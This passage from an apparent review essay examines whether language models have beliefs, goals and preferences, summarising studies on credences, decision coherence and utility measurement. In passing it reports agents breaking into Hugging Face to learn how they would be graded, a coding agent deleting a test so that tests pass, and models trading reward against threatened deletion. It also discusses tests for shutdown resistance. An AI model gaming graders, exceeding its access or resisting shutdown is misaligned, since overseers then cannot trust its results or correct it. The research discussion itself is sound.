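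Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but point out that a system can have an ability and fail to show it. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so their difficulty is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People have similar lapses, and many will say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

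The explanation of the "strawberry" mistake is good because it predicts that the model will have trouble with other tasks that depend on individual letters. If defenders of a model invent a new excuse for each failure, their attribution becomes as empty as the rigged one above.

The other argument is that we attribute beliefs to a model because its answers resemble a believer's, but its training to reproduce human text explains that resemblance without beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues don't find this decisive either, and think that both arguments tend to assume what they set out to prove. Millière and Buckner likewise warn against treating a model's training objective as a complete description of what it does. Similarly, natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people want things other than spreading their genes.

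The force of the imitation argument also depends on which view we hold. To predict what a good imitation of a careful programmer will do, we have to ask what a careful programmer would believe and want. So for an interpretationist, imitation is a rival explanation only where it predicts different behaviour from what we would expect given those beliefs and goals. For example, it might predict that a model will do much worse when a familiar problem appears in unfamiliar words. A representationalist would instead ask whether the model imitates believers by having states that work like beliefs.

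Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that our everyday habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think the models have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They recommend more caution about attributing consciousness, because that is a much more demanding claim.

### Goals, and whose they are

Having a goal may require less than having desires. Millière and Buckner describe philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Under this proposal, desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system has acquired through learning and uses in its reasoning. Most AI agents don't meet this requirement because their designers specify their goals.

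In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that these come from outside the system. On Shea's view, only living things so far have purposes of their own. Shea doesn't think that having them requires biological material, and sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop towards it.

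The philosopher Tom Cochrane reaches a similar conclusion in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). An AI agent may come up with unexpected sub-goals, but these make sense only as part of a task a person set. A footballer's attempt to run past a defender would likewise be pointless if nobody was trying to score.

According to Shea, AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want, so his view is not reassuring. A goal can be "imposed from outside" without being what the designers intended, because training can give a system a goal that nobody chose.

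For prediction, what a system pursues usually matters more than where the goal came from. If two delivery robots have the same beliefs and are equally set on delivering a parcel, both will look for a way round a closed road, even if one was given that purpose and the other somehow acquired it for itself. Shea (2026) says in *Representation and Agency* that whether a system's purpose is its own bears on AI ethics, the welfare of AI systems and how society should plan for them. Shea also says that systems can become more agent-like, regardless of whether their purposes are their own, by getting better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at a single purpose. This should make their behaviour easier to predict from their goals.

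Still, the origin of a goal can help predict behaviour in untested situations. An animal has an interest in staying alive whatever else it is doing. An AI agent whose only purpose is to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, but none afterwards. A researcher could test this by announcing a shutdown both before and after the agent finishes. Resistance afterwards would not prove that the agent had a purpose of its own, however, since it could have learned to resist shutdown from human writing.

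### Does talk of goals mislead?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, described the attack as part of a strategy to understand how the models would be graded. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this description treats the model as an independent actor and leaves out how commercial pressure shaped it. If policymakers hear only what the model was trying to do, they may hold the machine responsible instead of the company that designed it and decided what it could access. Salvaggio finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but wants people to also ask what its designers were trying to make it do.

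Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, defends intentional language as a way to predict behaviour in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. During the attack he discusses, agents formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, and some sacrificed themselves for the group while others argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke thinks that anyone who sees the agents as ordinary programs needs a separate explanation for each of these behaviours, while the idea that the agents are broadly human-like explains them all. This need not involve any claim about inner states, just as we can say that Amazon wants something without thinking that the company has a mind.

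"Broadly human-like" fits too many kinds of behaviour. Some people sacrifice themselves and others refuse to, so the description would have fitted whichever the agents had done. A more specific attribution would be a better test. If an agent wants a high score and believes that the grader reads only one file, it should put its effort into that file. If we tell it that the grader now reads a different file, it should move its effort there, but if we make the switch without telling it, its effort should stay where it was. All of these predictions follow from one short attribution, and each could easily turn out to be false.

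This is compatible with Salvaggio's point about responsibility. We can say that a dog bit someone because it wanted their sandwich and still blame the owner for letting it off the lead. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which developers increasingly build into AI systems. Policymakers who want to regulate those developers will need to know what goals the systems pursue and who gave them the means to do so.

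### What evidence would each side accept?

Suppose we want to know whether the coding agent that deleted a test wants tests to pass. An interpretationist would put the agent in many unfamiliar situations and check whether attributing this desire to it, together with plausible beliefs, predicts its choices better than simpler alternatives do. The attribution would fail if trivial changes in wording kept reversing what the agent did, or if we had to keep adding odd beliefs to save it. Cappelen and Dever would need only ordinary dealings with the agent to have good reason to say that it wants the tests to pass, and evidence from inside the network would not change their minds.

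A representationalist would look for a state inside the network that represents the tests passing and steers the agent towards making them pass. Changing that state should change the agent's behaviour across many tasks, unlike changing an entry in Block's table. Behavioural experiments would still be necessary, because we can tell a desire from a belief or an idle thought partly by its effects on behaviour.

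Deflationists differ in what could persuade them. Those who argue from brittle performance should change their minds if the agent does equally well on problems unlike anything in its training data. No such result would answer Jaeger's objection, which concerns what algorithms are, not how well they perform. Shea would need to know both how the agent currently behaves and whether its purposes arose within the system or came from outside.

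## Do language models act as if they had credences?

Interpretationists hold that a language model has a credence if attributing one predicts what the model does. In 2026 several research groups tested this by asking models for a probability and, separately, for a decision that should depend on it. The probability a model states is its elicited belief, and the probability that would explain its decisions is its revealed belief. If the model acts as if it had a credence, the two should agree.

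Inferring a language model's credences from its decisions is hard because decisions also depend on utilities, and nobody knows the model's utilities. Some researchers have looked for tests that work whatever the utilities are, while others have told the model which payoffs to use.

### An agent that is only roughly rational

Yamin and colleagues took the first approach. They needed an agent less strict than Savage's, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Their near-rational agent, which they call a perturbed utility maximiser, chooses a probability for each action instead of choosing a single action. Let *p* be its credence that a patient is ill and *v*ₐ(*p*) the expected utility of action *a* at that credence. The agent picks the action probabilities *q* that maximise

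Σ *q*ₐ*v*ₐ(*p*) − *C*(*q*),

where *C* is a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) cost that depends only on the action probabilities. Without this cost, the agent would always take the best action. One standard choice of *C* is lowest when all actions are equally likely. An agent with that cost and two actions takes the better one 73% of the time if it is better by one unit of utility, and 95% of the time if it is better by three. Another choice penalises departures from a default pattern of behaviour, much as developers often penalise a model during training for straying from an earlier version of itself.

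Utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's notes. Otherwise, as the opening section explained, an agent could get a utility of 1 for whatever it did. The restriction also rules out tastes for particular evidence. An agent that treats everyone whose notes mention swollen ankles may take swelling as a sign of illness, or it may just like treating people with swollen ankles. No observation could distinguish the two, so if such tastes were allowed, every use of evidence could count as a taste. Yamin and colleagues decided to count as belief whatever in the agent's decisions tracks the illness.

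### Two tests that need no utilities

The patient's notes affect this agent's choice only through its credence, *p*. Two patients with the same *p* therefore get the same action probabilities, and which action each one gets is a matter of chance. So among patients with the same *p*, you can't learn anything more about who is ill from the action. If the probability the agent states is its credence, the same must be true among patients for whom it states the same probability.

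For example, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 patients, half of whom are ill, and clears the other 60, a sixth of whom are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the model's decisions use information that this probability leaves out. No utility or loss function can reconcile the decisions with the stated probability. Neither can a strong dislike of losses or an uneven weighting of probabilities, as long as these affect the choice only through the credence.

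The second test concerns how choices change. Suppose the agent uses action probabilities *q* at credence *p*, and *q*′ at a higher credence *p*′. Each set is the best at its own credence, so

*q*·*v*(*p*) − *C*(*q*) ≥ *q*′·*v*(*p*) − *C*(*q*′), and

*q*′·*v*(*p*′) − *C*(*q*′) ≥ *q*·*v*(*p*′) − *C*(*q*),

where *q*·*v* is the average expected utility of acting with probabilities *q*. Adding the two inequalities removes the costs and leaves

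(*q*′ − *q*)·(*v*(*p*′) − *v*(*p*)) ≥ 0.

Let *d*ₐ be how much more action *a* is worth if the patient is ill than if they are healthy. Raising the credence from *p* to *p*′ changes the action's expected utility by (*p*′ − *p*)*d*ₐ, so *q*′·*d* must be at least *q*·*d*. This means that as its credence rises, the agent must not shift away from the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The researcher doesn't need to know *d*, because a computer can search for values that fit the choices. If there are none, no utilities can explain the choices.

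A model that states random numbers and acts at random passes the first test, so neither test is enough alone. But Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests are sufficient together. If a record of stated probabilities, actions and outcomes passes both, some near-rational agent whose credences are exactly the stated probabilities would produce the same record (though its cost function may have flat stretches). Without assumptions about utility, no further test on the same record could rule that agent out. Yamin and colleagues describe passing both tests as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

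A model could pass these tests even if it misreported its credences crudely. With only two possible states, the tests depend on which patients get the same stated probability and on the order of those probabilities, not on the numbers themselves. A model that always states the square of its credence, so that 0.6 becomes 0.36, passes whenever an honest one does. A model that states 10% when its credence is 90% does too, because its choices then fit an agent that prefers to treat healthy people. Comparing these reports with outcomes would show that they were inaccurate, but not that they were insincere, since an agent can sincerely hold inaccurate beliefs.

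### How models did in the clinic

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in children. For each task they used 200 patients and repeated every question five times. The model stated a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

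All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the language model's decision as a second input. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the other three. The task made as much difference as the model, with an average reduction of 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, but on heart disease the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1.

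The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with a weak version of the condition, and only Llama on the fever task violated it.

Noise in the models' answers may explain the failures on the first test. When a model repeated its estimate for the same patient, the answers typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the model has a steady credence but reports it noisily, a decision it makes in another conversation is a second noisy measure of that credence, and the two measures together give more information about the patient than one alone. The failures show that a single stated number doesn't capture everything that guides the model, but they don't show that the model has no credence.

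### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's credence as a hidden number and each answer as a noisy measurement of it. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case: one for a probability, two for a rating in one of five categories, and 13 for decisions.

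Twelve of the decisions were four problems, each worded in three ways. In one version, the model had to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. An agent that maximised expected points would give the same answer to all three versions.

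Let *z* be the hidden number for a case. On average the stated probability equals *z*, and the chance that the model acts is given by

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *x* is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). For each prompt, α and β determine the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time, and β alone determines how sharply it switches. Suppose the switch comes at 20%. With β = 4, the model acts 90% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 4% of the time when *z* is 0.1. With β = 1, these figures are 63% and 31%, so *z* tells us much less about what the model will do.

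The test is informative only if the formula is this simple. A single number can have endlessly many digits, so a flexible enough formula could store all 16 answers in those digits. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, and neither improved the predictions.

After fitting the formula on some cases, Smolin and Wilder took new cases and hid either all the decisions or all the probability reports. They estimated *z* from the answers they could see and used it to predict the hidden ones. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, even though Smolin and Wilder left out cases with unreadable answers. This removed 37% of one older model's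 Werewolf cases and almost none of the strongest models' cases.

Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test with a formula that included the instructed threshold and used the same α and β for every wording. They fitted it on two wordings and predicted answers to the third, did the same with domains, and then held out a wording and a domain together. For the best models, the formula still ranked almost all pairs correctly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models it lost much of its accuracy, so an observer would have to relearn how those models behave in each setting.

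For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. The noise explanation is consistent with both this result and the failures in the clinic, although the two seem to conflict. When Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from all 16 answers, the decisions of capable models added little information about the truth. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and models differed. Smolin and Wilder also asked the models to reason first, whereas the clinical prompts called for only an answer, though some of the models in the clinical tests can reason before they reply.

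### When the payoffs are known

Stating the payoffs can expose distortions that the utility-free tests miss. For example, if the model that states the square of its credence obeys an instruction to act once the probability reaches one third, it will switch when its stated probability is only about 11%. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models switched when their stated probabilities were close to the instructed threshold. This is evidence that the stated numbers are roughly right, provided that the models adopt the payoffs in the prompt.

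Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also fixed the evidence. They gave models a table of past samples with up to five yes-or-no features, then asked about a new sample whose true probability the researchers knew. Models decided whether to act under nine pairs of costs, which set the probability needed to justify acting at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A model that acts at every threshold up to 60% and at none from 70% reveals a belief between 60% and 70%. If it acts at 30%, declines at 40% and acts again at 50%, no single belief fits its choices.

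GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning switched exactly once in every case. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning switched exactly once in 71% of cases with no features and 45% of cases with five. Among cases with a single switch, the revealed and elicited beliefs were close for the strongest reasoning models and further apart for the others.

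Sun and colleagues also split each model's losses into two parts, one from acting on a stated belief that differs from the true probability and the other from not doing what the stated belief recommends. The second part is negative when a model makes better decisions than its stated beliefs recommend. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better in this way with five features, so here too a model's decisions seemed to reflect information missing from its stated beliefs.

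A mismatch between belief and action may also result from arithmetic errors. When Sun and colleagues put the probability in the prompt, so that the model only had to apply the costs, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the recommended action only 87% to 90% of the time. With medium reasoning, it did so reliably.

Small models do far worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Their stated probabilities also shifted when payoffs appeared, by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would produce. A model's credence that a student will drop out, for example, shouldn't depend on how expensive it is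 to help the student.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained the models to repeat their own earlier probability and take the action it implied, without telling them the true outcomes. This made the models much more coherent. Most of the improvement carried over to new subjects, but it carried over less well to new kinds of payoff. When the models answered immediately in those cases, 16% to 43% of their decisions still contradicted their stated beliefs.

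Training a model on decisions alone can improve its decisions without making its stated beliefs much more accurate. Sun and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for good decisions about hail warnings, and its losses fell by 18% of the maximum possible loss. Only 2 of those 18 percentage points came from more accurate beliefs. When the model had to state a probability before deciding, its losses fell by only 3 points in total. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to go straight from the weather report to the warning, bypassing its stated beliefs. So good decisions are not evidence that a model is using the probability it states. Developers can also train a model directly to make its decisions agree with its stated probabilities, and that agreement would then be weaker evidence that the model uses them.

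### Agents that act against what they report

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues 2026), a model moves around a small grid to collect a key and open a door. Okcu and colleagues used probes on the model's activations to estimate its beliefs about its situation, and used its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the model's actual move, given those beliefs. The gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less certain.

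These numbers depend on the estimated values, which predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from attributing the wrong values. A few failures were easier to interpret. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in its way when asked, and still walked into it.

The table compares how models did with and without reasoning.

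| Model and measure | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: cases that fit a single revealed belief, with five features | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5: loss from not following its stated belief, with three features, as a share of the maximum | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B: decisions that contradict the stated belief | 25–50% | 5–8% |
| gpt-oss-20b: belief-action gap in the grid | 0.467 | 0.268 |

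Strong models also sometimes act in ways that don't match their stated probabilities. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models to predict the direction of a market on questions that were provably unpredictable. The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% of the time when they also saw the most elaborate display of market data, but their stated probabilities barely changed. In one comparison, they committed in 36.8% of cases when shown invented figures and in 37.6% when shown real data.

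A near-rational agent's choices depend on the prompt only through its credence, so changing irrelevant parts of the prompt should not change its decision while its credence stays the same. The two utility-free tests could completely miss a model that violates this. If a question's outcome is unpredictable, the model's choice carries no information about it and so passes the first test. To detect the effect, a researcher has to vary irrelevant parts of the prompt and check whether the decision changes while the stated probability does not. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that stated beliefs and moves can also diverge in a chess variant with hidden information, and points to similar results for betting, using tools and responding to users' challenges.

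### Do the stated probabilities fit together?

A model could act on each probability it states even if those probabilities contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, putting each question in a separate conversation. One model gave a probability of 0.40 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range just above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. Anyone who could trade bets at prices matching these probabilities could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one and make a profit whatever the return.

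Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the largest such profit per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' forecasts were almost equally accurate. Questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the profit, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Random variation between conversations would produce some incoherence even in a model whose average answers were consistent.

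Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, look for contradictions both across separate conversations and within a single one. They treat consistency within a single conversation as the weaker requirement. There, a model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit, so it may be consistent without having a settled set of credences. Filbry and colleagues also found that models updated badly on new evidence when they answered without reasoning, and much better when they could reason and run code.

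Greater capability does not reduce every kind of incoherence. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never judged two events together more likely than one of them alone. But on 29% of a second set of questions, its probabilities moved in the wrong direction as a condition became stronger, about as often as those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yamin and colleagues found that no model was consistently the most coherent in their clinical tasks, and that models that acted in line with their beliefs did not necessarily state probabilities that were consistent with one another.

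People also give incoherent probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that when people judge three or more possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, their probabilities tend to add up to more than one. So incoherent probabilities do not show that a model has no beliefs, but they do mean that a credence attributed from its answer to one question may not predict its answer to a closely related one.

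### Model strength or the task?

Both matter, but they seem to explain different failures. The skill of applying stated payoffs to a probability improves with a model's general capability and with reasoning. Turning off reasoning in GPT-5.5 changes its results but not its weights, so the change can't come from what it learned in training. This skill explains most of the difference between the small models that contradict themselves in a single reply and the strong ones that Smolin and Wilder could predict so well.

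The failures that remain in strong models depend more on the situation. They appear when the prompt contains impressive but irrelevant material, when answers must be consistent across separate conversations, and in some tasks, such as one about heart disease, for reasons nobody has identified. Smolin and Wilder's cases had clear questions and mostly explicit payoffs, which makes coherence easier, whereas an agent at work usually has to judge for itself how bad a mistake would be.

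### Would a simple classifier pass?

Suppose a program uses a fixed statistical formula to estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease from their record. It prints the estimate when asked, and recommends screening if the estimate is above a threshold that the user can adjust. At any given threshold, its recommendation depends only on the printed estimate, so it passes the first of the utility-free tests perfectly. It passes the second because a higher estimate never makes it less likely to recommend screening.

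The program would do just as well on Smolin and Wilder's test, because one hidden number accounts for all its answers, with less noise than in any language model. If the engineer adds code to turn bets and penalties for errors into thresholds, the predictions will transfer to new wordings. With a second formula for Werewolf, they will also transfer to that new domain. Passing these tests therefore can't show that a language model has anything the program lacks.

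We can predict the program's behaviour at least as well by saying "it applies this formula and compares the result with the threshold" as by attributing a belief to it. Attributing a belief therefore adds nothing, although some interpretationists would say that the program has a very simple one. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, and the hidden number is useful there because it lets us predict some of the model's answers from others, which we could not otherwise do. We still can't use it to predict what the model will conclude from a new patient's notes, because Smolin and Wilder need some of the model's answers about a patient before they can predict the rest.

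The language model also works out for itself that a four-to-one bet and a 20% threshold call for the same choice, whereas the engineer had to work this out for the program. The model does this for patients, party games and survey experiments, a wider range of subjects than the program handles. However, the tests score only how well the answers fit one number, not how the system produced them.

Better evidence would come from decisions that nobody has reduced to a threshold. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will avoid certain painkillers, order a blood test and look for an explanation if the result is normal, while the screening program does none of this. If a language model's behaviour changed in all these ways when its estimate changed, the case for attributing a belief would be much stronger. Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions, and they name longer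 tasks as the next step.

For now, passing justifies the limited claim that, on questions of this kind, the model acts as if it had a credence close to the one it states. We can use this claim to predict the model's behaviour. If a strong model puts a bill's chances at 60%, we should expect it to accept the two-to-one bet from the opening example. If it declines, the wording of the offer is a more likely cause than a secret belief that the bill will fail, and we can check by offering the same bet in different words.

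## Do the choices of language models reveal stable preferences?

The experiments in the previous section either avoided the question of a model's utilities or told the model which payoffs to use. Other researchers try to measure the utilities themselves by asking models to choose between outcomes. Suppose a model says that it would rather receive a horse than a kayak. If this answer expresses a preference, we can expect four things of the model, and it might do some of them without the others:

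- Consistency within a question format: if it also picks the kayak over $10, it picks the horse over $10.
- Stability under rewording: it still picks the horse when the question is in French or the horse is listed second.
- Extension to new cases: it finds the horse even more attractive with a stable and a year's feed included.
- Power to motivate: it will do something to get the horse, such as work harder.

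### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included "You receive a horse" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about. It favoured pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few questions.

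Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Mazeika and colleagues used a formula that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published it in 1927. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one answer to the next, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

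where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the standard deviation of its utility, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. A computer finds the averages and standard deviations that best fit the model's answers.

The formula fitted more capable models better, and those models also answered more decisively. An agent that tossed a coin for every answer would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so for less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems, which emerge as the models get larger.

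### What the fitted utilities measure

The formula fixes utilities only relative to the noise in the model's answers. If a model picks the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the average utilities of the two options differ by about one standard deviation of the noise in that comparison, and if it picks the horse 98% of the time, by about two. Multiplying every average and every standard deviation by ten would leave all the probabilities the same, as would adding a constant to every average.

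This makes it hard to compare how strongly two models care about something, because a model whose answers vary less gets utilities that are further apart. Even the user's choice of temperature can have this effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns a 60% chance of answering "A" into a 69% chance, as the opening section explained, which doubles the gap in utility from 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities measured at different temperatures had a correlation above 0.99, but doubling every utility would not lower the correlation.

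A model that always gave the same answer would reveal only the order of its preferences, since any sufficiently large gap in value between two options fits a choice made ten times out of ten. Choice frequencies may also reflect how easy a comparison is. A model will presumably pick $11 over $10 every time, although the extra dollar is worth little. To fit this, the formula has to assign the two sums very different values or very little noise.

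Lotteries partly test whether the fitted utilities measure more than the order of a model's preferences. If they do, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models came closer to this.

The scale also has no natural zero, so the utilities can't show whether the model wants either the horse or the kayak. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a forum post about choices between tasks, follows a report by Anthropic in offering "do nothing" as an option and setting its rating at zero. A positive rating then means the model would rather do the task than do nothing.

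The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved. The rate is a poor measure of how strong the preference is. At the same ten-to-one rate, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life just 69% of the time if saving ten times as many lives raised utility by half a standard deviation of the noise, but 98% of the time if it raised utility by two standard deviations.

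### Is a consistent ranking a preference?

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same method to ask GPT-5.1 about every pair of 144 teaching scenarios. The model's preferences were not circular in 99.78% of the sets of three scenarios that Autenrieth checked, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its preferences.

Such figures show that something about the options determines the answer, but not that the answer reflects a preference. A program that always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank a list alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. These rankings were unrelated to the models' rankings by preference, but they show that a model can apply an arbitrary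 standard consistently. When asked what it prefers, a model might be applying a standard such as what most people would consider better.

### Changing the wording

Translating the options would expose the alphabetical program by changing their alphabetical order. Mazeika and colleagues tried seven languages, several wordings of the question, typing errors and different labels for the options, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. They reported these tests only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Slama and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients and, separately, to rank 36 of them in a single answer. The rankings from the two formats had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

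The order of the options matters more. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting other choices. Averaging is a sensible way to measure a preference, but a model in use usually sees its options in only one order, so someone who asks it to choose between two suppliers may get the first one only because it was listed first.

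Larger changes to the situation can shift choices more. Palmer (2026) describes research in which models divided money between themselves and others. Most favoured equal splits, but they moved towards keeping more when the researchers hid the social context. Hiding the context changes more than the wording, since a fair-minded person might also care less about an equal split if they didn't know anyone else was involved.

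Medical decisions provide a cleaner test. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the clinical tasks from the previous section, in which a model diagnoses a condition, rules it out or defers. From these decisions and the model's stated probabilities, they estimated the penalty the model places on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. As with Thurstonian utilities, multiplying the penalties and the noise by the same number doesn't change the predicted decisions. But the researchers set the penalty for a correct diagnosis at zero, so the ratios between the other penalties are fixed.

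The ratios changed substantially when Yamin and colleagues added to the prompt the probability that the same model had stated in another conversation. This gave the model no new evidence about the patient, yet it deferred less often, as if the cost it assigned to deferring had risen. They also gave models the true probability and used the costs estimated from the original decisions to predict how much the decisions would improve. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 when they estimated the costs again from the new decisions.

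When asked, the models reported costs that matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions. The inferred costs matched 61% to 82%, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about free speech, for example, might run from prison for critics of the government to strong legal protection for them. The researchers compared every step with the same 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times.

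When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each step with an outside statement, the rate at which they chose the step rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. This figure ranged from 10.1% for a model with only pre-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict. A model that picks the seven steps 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20 fails because of a single answer. Less strict measures gave more favourable results. A step's position on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back, and in 77% of cases the choices showed a statistically reliable trend.

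The test is also lenient in that a model passes if its choices don't change at all. This can be reasonable, since even the best step may be worse than the outside statement. But it means a high score doesn't always show that a model is sensitive to what is at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the lowest share of cases with a reliable trend, at 58%.

Larger models did not do better overall. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without reasoning, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed in 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3% respectively. It also made reliable trends less common in both models, so some of the improvement may come from choices that stay the same along the whole ladder. Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals in questions about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements among the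 people who wrote their training data.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) varied the strength of consequences for the model itself. In their game, a model chooses one, two or three points and is told to get as many as possible. In most versions, choosing three points also carries a threatened penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing two points earns the model free time. They tested eight models on six consequences (48 combinations) and collected 50 answers at each level of severity.

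The level made a statistically significant difference in 23 combinations. However, Mikaelson and colleagues considered only five meaningfully coherent, and classed 26 as showing no trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the third point more often as the threatened restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Claude Opus 4.1 showed a significant response only to the threat of deletion.

These results are weaker evidence of incoherence than they may seem. A model that always takes three points may be following its instructions, which is coherent. The criteria for coherence also required the choices to move steadily in one direction. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points depending on the severity of the restrictions, but its response counted as weak because the shift was irregular. With 50 answers per level, chance alone could produce small reversals.

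### Choosing a task and doing it

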